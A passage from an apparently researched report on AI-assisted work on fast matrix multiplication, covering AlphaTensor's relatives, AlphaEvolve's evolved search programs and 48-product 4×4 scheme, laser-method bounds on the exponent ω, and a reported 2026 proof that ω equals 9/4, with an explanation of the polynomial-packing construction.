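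| Part of AlphaTensor | Quantum circuits | Sorting routines |
|---|---|---|
| State: the remaining tensor | Same, but symmetric | Program so far, memory and registers |
| Move: three lists of weights | One list | One processor instruction |
| Network: attention across three grids | Attention on one grid | Separate components for program and registers |
| Training data: own games and random tensors | Own games and random symmetric tensors with gadgets | Own games |
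| Symmetries: changes of basis, signed permutations | Changes of basis modulo 2, permutations | A fixed order for registers and memory |
| Reward: −1 per product | −1 per T gate, with bonuses for gadgets | Correct outputs, and length or running time |
| Check: an empty board | Same | Correct outputs on test inputs |

The quantum system has a close counterpart to every part of AlphaTensor, whereas AlphaDev keeps only AlphaZero's cycle of search and training.

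AlphaTensor's synthetic demonstrations are useless for sorting, but the idea behind them, building training examples by starting from the answer, works for other problems. Chen and Jiang describe AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for geometry problems that learned from more than 100 million artificial problems made by generating theorems at random. It solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry's developers reused the idea but had to write a new generator.

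Even AlphaZero's cycle is of little use for a problem that has no exact rules, such as finding a drug that lowers blood pressure. A program could treat a molecule as a state and change one atom per move. But nobody can calculate exactly how a patient will respond, so without a trial the system could not work out the result of a move, calculate a reliable reward or check the final answer.

### A general method is not a general agent

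AlphaZero is a *general method*, meaning that people can use it to build systems for many problems. A *general agent* would be a single trained system that can take on a new problem without anyone rebuilding it. Much of the disagreement about how specialised AlphaTensor is comes from confusing the two.

The method is general. It has produced matrix multiplication schemes, quantum circuits, sorting routines, and strong players of chess, shogi and Go. Its reward can be anything a computer can score. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest applying it to hash functions, which assign data to places in a table. A good hash function rarely assigns two items to the same place, and a program can count how often that happens.

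AlphaTensor was also general within its family of problems. One trained network handled all 20 formats up to 5×5×5, and training on several formats at once improved the results. TensorGame also fits any other operation that such a tensor can describe, such as multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix.

Zen, Nägele and Marquardt (2025), in *Reusability Report*, tried to make AlphaTensor-Quantum more general by training a single agent on 100,000 random circuits with five to eight qubits, instead of training it for one application. The agent then simplified new circuits in about 20 seconds each, without further training, and on average it did better than agents trained on circuits of a single size.

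The results got worse as the circuits grew. The agents needed fewer T gates than a pair of standard programs on more than 45% of test circuits overall, but on only about 23% of those with eight qubits. The standard programs were also much faster, taking about 0.06 seconds for a 15-qubit circuit. Zen and colleagues used far less computation than DeepMind and did not tune their settings, so more computation and tuning might improve the results.

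Zen and colleagues also tested their agents on three of DeepMind's benchmark circuits, which none of the agents had seen. An agent trained only on synthetic demonstrations matched DeepMind's best results on all three, with and without gadgets. Agents that had also trained on random circuits did worse with gadgets, needing 12 to 14 T gates on two circuits for which DeepMind had reported four. Perhaps training on random circuits made them less suited to the regular circuits that engineers care about. Even their "general agent" handles only small quantum circuits.

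AlphaTensor's trained network was also narrower than its method. It accepted only arrays of up to 25×25×25 numbers and proposed only lists of weights. It could not play TensorGame for 6×6 matrices, whose board measures 36×36×36, or find a program that sorts three numbers. AlphaDev started from scratch, using nothing AlphaTensor had learned in a week of training. Mankowitz and colleagues take the VarInt result as a strong sign that AlphaDev can generalise, but they had to train it again with new test inputs and a new reward.

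Each new task also needs an expert to find a suitable game. For quantum circuits, specialists had discovered the link with tensors years before DeepMind used it. Chen and Jiang describe the same kind of work in graph theory, where researchers have used reinforcement learning to disprove conjectures. A state is a network of points and links, and a move adds or removes a link. The reward measures how badly the network violates the conjecture, with extra terms to preserve properties such as being connected. Each conjecture needs its own reward. AlphaZero does none of this design work, which takes a great deal of insight.

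Systems based on language models, including those that write search programs, can take on more of this work. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent whose goal in one run was to improve any record in a table of sorting networks for 25 to 40 inputs. It chose 31 inputs, where the best known network has 180 comparison steps, and used a program that checks all 2³¹ sequences of zeros and ones in 8–15 seconds. Passing this check proves that a pure sorting network is correct. The agent could choose a problem and test its answers, but it did not beat the record.

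### Problems that do not fit

Drug discovery lacks the exact, cheap rules that AlphaTensor relied on. Other problems fail for different reasons:

- *Proving that 22 products are too few for 3×3 matrices.* TensorGame can find schemes but cannot rule them out. A game about proofs would need a different kind of move and a way to score an unfinished proof, whose distance from completion is usually unknown.
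- *Finding the exponent ω.* Each TensorGame has one fixed format, and a scheme for that format gives only an upper limit on ω.
- *Predicting the shape of a protein.* A computer cannot produce correct examples simply by choosing a shape and working backwards. AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had determined in laboratories.
- *Inventing a useful mathematical definition.* Its value may become clear only after years of work by other people, so there is no score to train on.

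Some of these problems may suit other kinds of AI, and AlphaFold is an obvious example. They just don't suit AlphaTensor's recipe.

### Specialising on purpose

DeepMind also had good reasons to choose a narrow design. Each of AlphaTensor's moves takes little computation, and its network does not have to learn language or general knowledge. The form of its output is predictable, because it can only produce lists of small whole numbers. If training goes badly, the developers lose only computing time.

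The guarantee of correctness depends on the problem as much as on the system. AlphaDev's sorting routines passed a complete set of tests, but its VarInt routine was checked with only 80 tests, chosen to cover common uses, and a program could pass all of them and still fail on another input.

AlphaTensor-Quantum's guarantee covers only part of the process. Ruiz and colleagues confirmed that each list of moves adds up to the right tensor. Where they could, they used a separate program to check the translation from circuit to tensor, but the program was slow on large circuits and sometimes could not decide whether two circuits were equivalent. They did not turn the optimised lists back into complete circuits.

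Even more specialised methods weaken the efficiency argument for DeepMind's systems. Flip graphs, FastTODD and Ullrich and Hack's search are each built around one kind of problem, and none needs a neural network. They run on far more modest hardware than DeepMind's systems and match or beat many of the same results. They are usually the better choice for solving a single well-understood problem with little computing power. DeepMind's systems still did better where no good starting solution was available, where a program's length was a poor guide to its speed, and on the finite-field circuits, where the best circuit looked very different from the one people had started with.

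## 2023 to August 2026: language models that write the search program

AlphaTensor and its relatives needed experts to turn each problem into a game and build a network to play it. In 2023 DeepMind began trying a language model, already trained on text and code, to write programs that look for solutions. A computer runs each program and scores what it finds. The system searches through possible programs, one of which may then output a matrix multiplication scheme.

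A program that searches for multiplication schemes can be much easier to improve than the schemes themselves. A 4×4 scheme with 48 products has 2,304 weights, and changing one of them almost always makes the scheme incorrect. The search program may have a few hundred lines, many changes to it do no harm, and it can also search for schemes for other matrix sizes. A language model can apply many programming techniques when it edits the program, so researchers don't have to list the allowed changes.

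Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced FunSearch, DeepMind's first system of this kind, in 2023. It improved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, which typically described how to construct a mathematical object from scratch. Its language model was small and trained only on code, and larger models did not help. FunSearch needed a million or more proposals, so each test could take at most 20 minutes on one processor.

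### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch's successor is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AlphaEvolve*. It can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and it can spend hours testing one program on many chips. Thousands of proposals are enough, because the language models are much more capable. It works like this:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an *evaluator*, a second program that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. Special comments mark the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program must run, but it can be very crude.
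2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt together with their scores. The person can add equations, research papers or advice.
3. A language model proposes an edit, written as passages to find in the code and new text to replace them.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator. Easy tests come first, and a program that does badly on them goes no further.
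5. It stores the new program and its scores in a database. The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the very best, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.
6. It goes back to step 2.

The 2025 version used two of Google's language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash made many quick proposals, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro made fewer but better ones. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as combining breadth with depth. Language models often make confident mistakes, but here a bad proposal only wastes some computing time, because it gets a low score.

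### A program that finds schemes

For matrix multiplication, the starting program was an ordinary numerical search. It filled the lists u, v and w with random numbers, added up the rank-one terms and measured how far the sum was from the matrix multiplication tensor. It then used *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes all the numbers a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Alternating least squares, a closely related method, adjusts one group of numbers at a time.

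The evaluator ran each candidate program on several formats, with many random starts for each. It rounded every weight to the nearest whole number or half so that the scheme could be checked exactly. The score combined the fewest products that the program achieved for each format with the share of random starts that achieved that number. A program could therefore score higher by matching a known record more reliably, even if it did not break it.

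The program that found the 48-product scheme for 4×4 matrices was the result of 15 successive edits. Novikov and colleagues published the code, and these are the main changes:

- It adds a penalty for weights that are far from whole numbers and halves. The penalty starts at zero and grows, so the weights can move freely at first and settle later.
- It adds random noise to the weights, to the gradients and even to the target tensor. The noise in the weights fades to nothing by the end of the run.
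- When it measures the error, it sometimes replaces a few weights with random numbers. A comment in the code calls this a "hallucination loss" and says it encourages exploration.
- It penalises large weights, and it regularly squeezes any that exceed a limit, which itself rises and falls every 2,000 steps. This may keep the search away from schemes that are only approximate.

Most of these are familiar machine-learning techniques, and Smirnov was already pushing weights towards a limited set of values in 2013. In AlphaEvolve, however, a language model chose the techniques, wrote the code and combined them, guided only by the scores. AlphaEvolve is a general system, but it solved this problem by writing another program specialised in decomposing tensors.

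People still made some important choices. The published code shows that the starting program already used complex numbers, so AlphaEvolve did not have to introduce them. The researchers also decided to allow halves, and their prompt asked for weights close to whole numbers. For some formats, they got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

### Fourteen better formats

Novikov and colleagues tried 54 formats. AlphaEvolve matched the best known multiplication count in 38 of them, beat it in 14 and fell short in two. These are the 14 improvements, with the exponent that each count gives for large matrices:

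| Format | Previous best | AlphaEvolve | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4×5 | 33 | 32 | 2.819 |
| 2×4×7 | 46 | 45 | 2.837 |
| 2×4×8 | 52 | 51 | 2.836 |
| 2×5×6 | 48 | 47 | 2.821 |
| 3×4×6 | 56 | 54 | 2.798 |
| 3×4×7 (complex) | 66 | 63 | 2.805 |
| 3×4×8 | 75 | 74 | 2.829 |
| 3×5×6 | 70 | 68 | 2.813 |
| 3×5×7 | 82 | 80 | 2.825 |
| 4×4×4 (complex) | 49 | 48 | 2.792 |
| 4×4×5 | 62 | 61 | 2.814 |
| 4×4×7 | 87 | 85 | 2.825 |
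| 4×4×8 (complex) | 98 | 96 | 2.822 |
| 4×5×6 | 93 | 90 | 2.820 |

Only three of the schemes, those for 3×4×6, 3×4×7 and 4×4×4, have a lower exponent than Strassen's 2.807, and none comes close to the 2.7743 of Smirnov's 2013 scheme. At about the same time, Kauers and Wood used random walks on flip graphs to find a 90-product scheme for 4×5×6.

AlphaEvolve equalled AlphaTensor's 47 products for 3×4×5 and 76 for 4×5×5. It fell behind on 4×4×9, with 108 products against 104, and on 6×6×6, with 156 against 153. Beyond 5×5×5, the evolved programs often ran out of memory with 1,000 random starts on a single graphics processor.

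### Forty-eight products for 4×4 matrices

The 4×4 scheme attracted the most attention. Its weights are *complex numbers* of the form a + bi, where i² = −1 and a and b are whole numbers or halves. The scheme is correct for all real and complex matrices, whereas AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme works only modulo 2.

Because its weights are complex, the scheme multiplies complex sums even when the matrix entries are real, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Used once on 4×4 real matrices, the scheme could therefore need more real multiplications than the standard method's 64. The extra work is only a constant factor, so it does not affect the exponent of 2.792.

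Because the weights are exact, checking the 4,096 Brent equations is enough to determine whether the scheme is correct. DeepMind published code that does this. Within days, Xu (2025) described an independent check in *AlphaEvolve Matmul Verification*. Xu wrote out the scheme's formulas for all 16 entries of the answer and expanded them with a computer algebra program. This took a few seconds, and every formula simplified to the correct one. Xu also tried to prove the result in Lean but got stuck because Lean's standard tool for algebra did not replace i² with −1. This limitation of the tool casts no doubt on the scheme.

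Kaporin probably found a 48-product scheme for complex 4×4 matrices before AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues call the first method to do so. In 2024, Kaporin's *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* reported schemes with 48 products for 4×4 and 32 for 2×4×5. AlphaEvolve's list of improvements includes both results. Kaporin rewrote the Brent equations with several times fewer unknowns and then solved them numerically, without a language model. The paper cites a check that the 4×4 scheme is exact only "up to the floating point tolerance", or within the computer's rounding errors, which is weaker evidence than an exact check.

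The number 48 is even older if the entries are ordinary numbers, for which xy = yx. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* traces this line of work to a method that Winograd published in 1967, two years before Strassen's. The trick is to add entries of A to entries of B before multiplying:

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

The first two terms on the right are part of an entry of the answer. The term a₁a₂ depends only on the row of A, and b₁b₂ only on the column of B, so each needs to be calculated only once per row or column. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries takes two multiplications of this kind, or 32 in all. Each of the four rows and four columns takes two more, which brings the total to 48. A later formula by Rosowski takes 46.

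Multiplying out the left side gives b₂a₂, and the method relies on this being equal to a₂b₂. These methods therefore cannot be used recursively, which is why Novikov and colleagues mention them in a footnote. The new result is a 48-product method that never swaps the order of the factors.

### Getting rid of the complex numbers

A month after DeepMind's announcement, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) showed that the complex numbers were unnecessary. The paper rewrote AlphaEvolve's scheme in new coordinates, using the same kind of change of basis that AlphaTensor applied to its boards. The new version still used 48 products, but all its weights were ordinary fractions.

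Dumas and colleagues illustrate the idea in reverse by introducing complex weights into Strassen's scheme. A change of basis that multiplies one coordinate by i turns the product (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) into (a₁₁ − i·a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂). The resulting scheme is still correct, and 2×2 matrices don't need complex weights, so such weights can come from the choice of coordinates alone. To find coordinates that remove them from AlphaEvolve's scheme, they studied its symmetries, the changes of basis that only reorder its 48 products. They also converted the 63-product scheme for 3×4×7. The 96-product scheme for 4×4×8 needs no separate conversion because two copies of the 4×4 scheme use the same number of products.

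The new scheme works in any arithmetic that allows division by two, which excludes arithmetic modulo 2. Dumas and colleagues also reduced the number of additions, bringing the total for large n × n matrices to about 10.84 · n^2.7925 operations, compared with about 7 · n^2.807 for Strassen's scheme. If both recursions run down to single numbers, the new scheme needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about six trillion rows. Doing most of the computation in different coordinates and converting back at the end lowers the constant from 10.84 to 7. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, from March 2026, aims to reduce rounding errors.

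Dumas and colleagues needed some inspired guesses to find their coordinates. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, replaced the guesses with a systematic test, which either finds an equivalent scheme without complex numbers or proves that there is none. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Write the weights of each product as three small matrices O, P and Q, and multiply these together. A change of basis turns the result M into XMX⁻¹, with the same X for every product in the scheme.
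2. The *conjugate* of a matrix is what one gets by replacing i with −i everywhere. A matrix contains no i exactly when it equals its conjugate.
3. If some X removes i from all 48 matrices at once, there must be a matrix S for which SM equals the conjugate of M times S, for every M. These equations are linear in the entries of S, so a computer can solve them easily.
4. If no suitable S exists, no change of basis can make the scheme real. If one does exist, more linear equations give X. The same procedure, with O, P and Q multiplied in a different order, gives the other two matrices that the change of basis needs.

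The test reproduced the results of Dumas and colleagues. It also proved that Kaporin's 48-product scheme has no real equivalent, so it cannot be equivalent to AlphaEvolve's. An extension of the method shows that AlphaEvolve's complex schemes have no equivalents with whole-number weights, so switching to an equivalent scheme cannot remove the halves.

### Fifty other problems, and Google's own computers

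AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 problems from several branches of mathematics. The goal in each was to find the best object by some measure, such as the tightest packing of shapes into a container. The system matched the best known object in about 75% of the problems and improved on it in about 20%.

For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs that ran under a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds. Each new program tried to improve the best object found so far. Early programs were good at making large gains from a random start, and later ones at fine adjustments, so the final object often came from several different programs run in sequence.

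The *kissing number problem* asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. It also lowered an upper bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

The success rate is impressive but hard to interpret. DeepMind selected the problems, and most of the new discoveries were on questions that the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested. Novikov and colleagues note that many of the matched records may already be the best possible. An improvement can also be tiny, as in the Erdős example.

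The engineering gains are easier to value. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred it to a solution based on deep reinforcement learning, AlphaTensor's method, because it performed better and engineers can read and debug a few lines of code. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to cut large matrices into tiles for Google's chips. This made one important multiplication routine 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, without changing the number of multiplications.

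Novikov and colleagues place AlphaTensor among systems for "limited settings that focus on a single problem", and stress that AlphaEvolve beat the records for matrix multiplication despite being general-purpose. The comparison is slightly unfair to AlphaTensor, whose rules excluded the 48-product scheme. But the broader claim is right, because AlphaTensor would have needed a new game and network for each of those 50 problems, while AlphaEvolve needed a new evaluator and starting program.

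DeepMind tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. Matrix multiplication results got worse without the database of past programs, without background information in the prompt, and when AlphaEvolve could change only the error formula instead of the whole file. They also got worse with a single small language model, so unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve should improve as language models do. The results are averages over three runs, which makes them more reliable than the single numbers reported for AlphaTensor.

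Other groups have been more successful at rebuilding AlphaEvolve than AlphaTensor. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source systems of the same type. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. These groups have much less to reconstruct because a ready-made language model replaces AlphaTensor's week of training.

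### What people still have to supply

AlphaEvolve can work on a problem only if a program can score the answers. Novikov and colleagues call this its main limitation, since many experiments in the natural sciences need a laboratory. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to define, such as how simple a program is, but the researchers had not optimised AlphaEvolve for this.

The evaluator also determines how far a result can be trusted. In matrix multiplication, a scheme that satisfies the Brent equations is proven correct for every pair of matrices. When AlphaEvolve sped up a routine used in language models, the evaluator compared the new version's output with the original's on random inputs, a test that can miss rare errors. Human experts then had to confirm that the final version was correct for all inputs.

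Someone also has to decide whether the program should contain the solution itself, construct one from a rule, or search for one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that construction rules suit problems with very symmetrical solutions and that search programs suit the rest. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, a human programmer likewise starts the process by providing expert instructions, example code and an evaluator.

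*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining their problem descriptions. They often noticed a missing constraint or a badly designed score only when they saw the first results. Specialists still had to work out exactly what to ask for, even though the language model now designed the search.

### The laser method

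In August 2026 DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on the exponent ω itself. Small schemes are of little help here, because the best bounds come from a very different construction. Every improvement in the past 40 years has used the *laser method*, which gets at matrix multiplication indirectly:

1. Start with a tensor that is not a matrix multiplication tensor but takes very few products for its size. The usual choice is one that Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990. In the version used here, it takes about seven products.
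2. Nest it in itself many times, as one does with Strassen's scheme. Each level multiplies the number of products by about seven.
3. The resulting giant tensor contains a vast number of matrix multiplications, but they overlap because they share entries. Set some of the entries to zero, so that the remaining multiplications have nothing in common.
4. Count what is left. By a theorem of Schönhage, if K separate multiplications of s×s matrices take R products altogether, then K · s^ω is at most R.

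*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, October 2026) gives a solution in which every eight levels of nesting multiply the number of products by 7⁸, or 2^22.459, the number of separate matrix multiplications by 2^8.106, and the size of the matrices by 2^6.053. Therefore 8.106 + 6.053ω is at most 22.459, so ω is at most about 2.371.

The difficult part is deciding what to set to zero. The giant tensor consists of many types of piece, and thousands of proportions describe how much of each type to keep. Keeping more separate multiplications tends to make each one smaller, so the choice is a compromise. *Combination loss analysis*, a refinement from 2023, keeps some combinations of pieces that earlier versions threw away. It turns the choice into an optimisation problem in which any permitted set of proportions, even if it is not the best, proves an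 upper limit on ω. As with schemes, one can therefore use any method to find a solution, as long as one can check it.

### From 2.371339 to 2.371177

The previous record, set in 2025, came from analysing the tensor three levels deep, with about 25,000 adjustable numbers. A fourth level allows better bounds but requires about 7 million, too many for the software used until then. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues made the larger problem manageable in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). The team included Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had both worked on earlier records.

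The old program went through a large, irregular tree of pieces one by one. Dupont and colleagues padded the tree with dummy pieces until it was regular enough for a graphics processor to handle many parts at once. They also rewrote the proportions so that they always add up to one, which made the problem solvable by gradient descent. These changes alone lowered the bound by 0.000097.

They then gave the optimisation program to AlphaEvolve. The evaluator ran each new version for about five hours on one graphics processor and used the resulting bound as the score. Each version started from the best solution its parent had found. AlphaEvolve lowered the bound by another 0.000065, to 2.371177. That was about 40% of the total improvement, and the rest came from the human reformulation. Finally, the researchers rounded the solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything without rounding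 errors.

| Year | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2.375477 |
| 2014 | 2.3728639 |
| 2021 | 2.3728596 |
| 2023 | 2.371866 |
| 2024 | 2.371552 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | 2.371159 |

In total, the exponent fell by 0.000162 from the 2025 record. If only the exponent mattered, this would save about 0.2% of the operations for matrices with a million rows. In practice it saves nothing, because algorithms of this kind are relevant only for astronomically large matrices, as Moran and colleagues point out. The gain was still respectable for the field. Dupont and colleagues note that most improvements since 1990 have been about as small, and they expected anything much larger to require new mathematical ideas.

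In October, a programmer using the name BSD released a solution that lowered the bound on ω to 2.371169, and Zadeh then lowered it to 2.371159. Zadeh made many pieces share the same proportions, which reduced the 7 million numbers to 212,820, and adjusted the step sizes so that rare pieces did not get stuck. Zadeh used generative AI tools for the exploration and the software but does not mention AlphaEvolve. Anyone can check the result with a short program that needs only standard Python. A general-purpose model soon made the record obsolete by proving that ω is 9/4.

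## October and November 2026: a general-purpose model settles the exponent

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers that an unreleased AI model had produced. One proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The previous best upper bound was about 2.3712. On 24 November the company added a proof that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model". The model was not built for matrix multiplication, and it worked from research questions rather than a game designed by experts. The same release also covers graph theory, logic and quantum computing.

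Between 1990 and August 2026, researchers lowered the upper bound on the exponent by 0.0043 in total. The new result lowered it by 28 times as much. If only the exponent mattered, multiplying matrices with a million rows would take about a fifth as many operations as the previous bound implied.

The lower bound was the bigger surprise, because many researchers expected ω to be 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), but he admitted that such opinions are hard to tell from wishful thinking. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in 2, which he doubted, though he had no strong argument for a larger value. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving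 P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

### The idea behind the upper bound

OpenAI's upper bound came in three preprints. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) sets out their order. The first improved the old record only slightly, with a more elaborate version of the laser method. The second lowered the bound to 2.258, and the third lowered it to 9/4. Li argues that a new technique he calls the *untwisting lemma* is central to the work. It removes an obstacle that dates to 1987.

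In that year Strassen introduced the laser method, using a tensor that q + 1 products can approximate as closely as one likes. Combining it with two rotated copies of itself takes (q + 1)³ products. The result contains several multiplications of q×q matrices, arranged in a pattern that looks like a 2×2 matrix multiplication. If the pattern really worked as one, the whole thing would multiply matrices of size 2q, and therefore

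(2q)^ω ≤ (q + 1)³.

But the pieces do not line up, because the same index labels the rows in one piece and the columns in another. Strassen solved this by discarding enough pieces that the rest had nothing in common. With enough nesting, that leaves about four separate q×q multiplications per level, so 4 · q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³. The best choice, q = 5, gives ω < 2.479. Later versions of the laser method used a better tensor and discarded less.

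The untwisting lemma shows that the pieces can be made to line up, with an overhead that becomes negligible with enough nesting. The first formula then holds, and q = 3 gives 6^ω ≤ 64, or ω < 2.322. This bound, which comes from applying the lemma to Strassen's own tensor, is better than any that people found in the following 39 years.

Lowering the bound to 9/4 (2.25) required a new idea, because Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had proved in 2015 that a broad version of the laser method, applied to the usual Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, cannot give a bound below 2.3078. OpenAI's second preprint used the smallest of these tensors, which describes multiplying short polynomials and dropping the highest powers. The third preprint used the tensor for full polynomial multiplication, which keeps every power.

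### Seven products from five

OpenAI's proof, which applies to complex numbers, shows that fast algorithms exist but does not construct them. Amir Shpilka (2026) soon gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, posted on 27 October. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) followed three days later with a construction that uses only whole-number arithmetic.

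Pass starts with polynomials. A polynomial such as 3 + 5z can be written as a list of its coefficients, here (3, 5), and multiplying it by z shifts the list one place to the right. Polynomials are useful here because multiplying them takes few products. Multiplying each entry of a list of length a by each entry of a list of length b takes ab products, but a + b − 1 are enough if one evaluates both polynomials at that many points, multiplies the values at each point and reconstructs the answer. The entries can also be matrices, so Pass's plan is to turn one large matrix multiplication into the multiplication of long polynomials with small matrices as entries.

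The tool for this is a *packing*, which computes many polynomial products from fewer. Suppose one wants to multiply the same polynomial A, of length 2, by six others, P₁ to P₆, also of length 2. Five multiplications are enough:

1. Form five combinations: E₁ = P₁ − zP₂, E₂ = P₂ − zP₃, and so on up to E₅ = P₅ − zP₆. Because of the shift, each has length 3.
2. Multiply A by each of the five.
3. Shift the results by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 places and add them up. The −zAP₂ in the first cancels the zAP₂ in the second, and so on down the line. Such a sum is called *telescoping*. Only AP₁ − z⁵AP₆ remains.
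4. AP₁ has length 3, so it ends before z⁵AP₆ begins, and one can read it off directly. Subtracting AE₁ from AP₁ gives zAP₂, which gives AP₂. The same step then gives AP₃ and the rest.

This achieves nothing by itself, because the five combinations are longer than the original polynomials. The gain comes from positions 3 and 4 of the sum, which are empty because AP₁ fills positions 0 to 2 and AP₆ fills positions 5 to 7. OpenAI's model found a way to fit part of another product there.

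Take a further polynomial Q with three entries. Multiply each entry by a small number ε and add one to the last position of each of E₁, E₂ and E₃. That position is already in use, so the combinations do not get any longer. The sum in step 3 now also contains ε times AQ, shifted by two places:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main terms | AP₁ | AP₁ | AP₁ | – | – | −AP₆ | −AP₆ | −AP₆ |
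| Terms with ε | – | – | AQ, 1st | AQ, 2nd | AQ, 3rd | AQ, 4th | – | – |

Positions 3 and 4 contain only the two middle entries of AQ, multiplied by ε, so dividing by ε gives those entries exactly. In the other positions, the terms with ε are errors that vanish as ε shrinks to zero, as in border rank, and a standard technique later removes ε altogether. So five multiplications give seven results: six full products and one *middle product*, which consists of only the middle entries.

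In general, c multiplications give c + 1 full products and one middle product, provided that c is large enough to leave a gap.

### From packing to block recursion

For large c, a packing gains little. If all the polynomials have length L and c is 3L, the number of results is (1 + 2/c) times the number of multiplications, while the right-hand polynomials become (1 + 3/c) times as long. Pass amplifies the gain by using polynomials in several variables.

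With two variables, x and y, we can arrange (c + 2)² right-hand polynomials in a square table, then pack every column using x and every row using y, in that order, leaving c² multiplications. With 2d variables, the gain is (1 + 2/c)²ᵈ. Half of the variables use a mirror-image packing, which gives c + 1 middle products and one full product.

However, the results do not all have the same form. One may be a full product in x and a middle product in y, and another the reverse. Pass keeps only those that are full in exactly half of the variables, which reduces their number by at most a factor of d + 1. Swapping the names of x and y would then make the forms agree, but all the products share A, so renaming its variables for one product would change the others. Pass solves this old problem of mismatch by giving each product its own left-hand polynomial, which requires about twice as many multiplications.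 For large d, these losses are small compared with the gain.

The remaining steps lead to an ordinary recursive algorithm:

1. Multiplying one A by w different polynomials is a matrix multiplication in which the right-hand matrix has w columns. A packing therefore reduces the number of columns.
2. Exchanging the roles of A, B and the output gives two more packings. One reduces the number of rows and the other the inner dimension that A and B share. Combining all three shrinks the matrices in every direction and uses 6d variables.
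3. A round applies the combined packing twice, once to lengthen the polynomials on one side and once for the other. It divides the matrix dimensions by about (1 + 2/c)^(4d) and multiplies the polynomial lengths by about 1 + 3/c.
4. After enough rounds, each matrix has shrunk to a single block. If the polynomials then have length L, evaluating them at enough points finishes the job with on the order of L^(6d) block products.
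5. The result is a fixed recipe, like Strassen's, that multiplies v×v matrices of blocks with r products. Applying it to blocks within blocks gives an exponent of log r / log v.

Each round multiplies v by about (1 + 2/c)^(4d) and r by about (1 + 3/c)^(6d). For large c, the logarithms of these factors are close to 8d/c and 18d/c, so the exponent approaches 18/8, or 9/4. Without the extra product that fills the gap, the gain would be 1 + 1/c and the lengthening 1 + 2/c, and the exponent would be 12/4 = 3, no better than the ordinary method.

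Pass's precise formula, with d as large as necessary, gives these exponents:

| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

A value of 10 is enough to beat the laser method. But with c = 10 and d = 10, a single packing starts from 10²⁰ multiplications, and d may have to be much larger before the gain outweighs the losses. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", the field's term for methods that would be faster only on impossibly large inputs.

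Extending the bound to every field took more work. A *field* is any arithmetic in which one can divide by everything except zero, such as the fractions, the complex numbers or arithmetic modulo 2. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) notes that multiplying polynomials by evaluation requires at least a + b − 2 different numbers, and arithmetic modulo 2 has only two. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that Houxi Lü adapted the key step, and that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam then obtained 9/4 over every field.

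### Why no algorithm can beat 9/4

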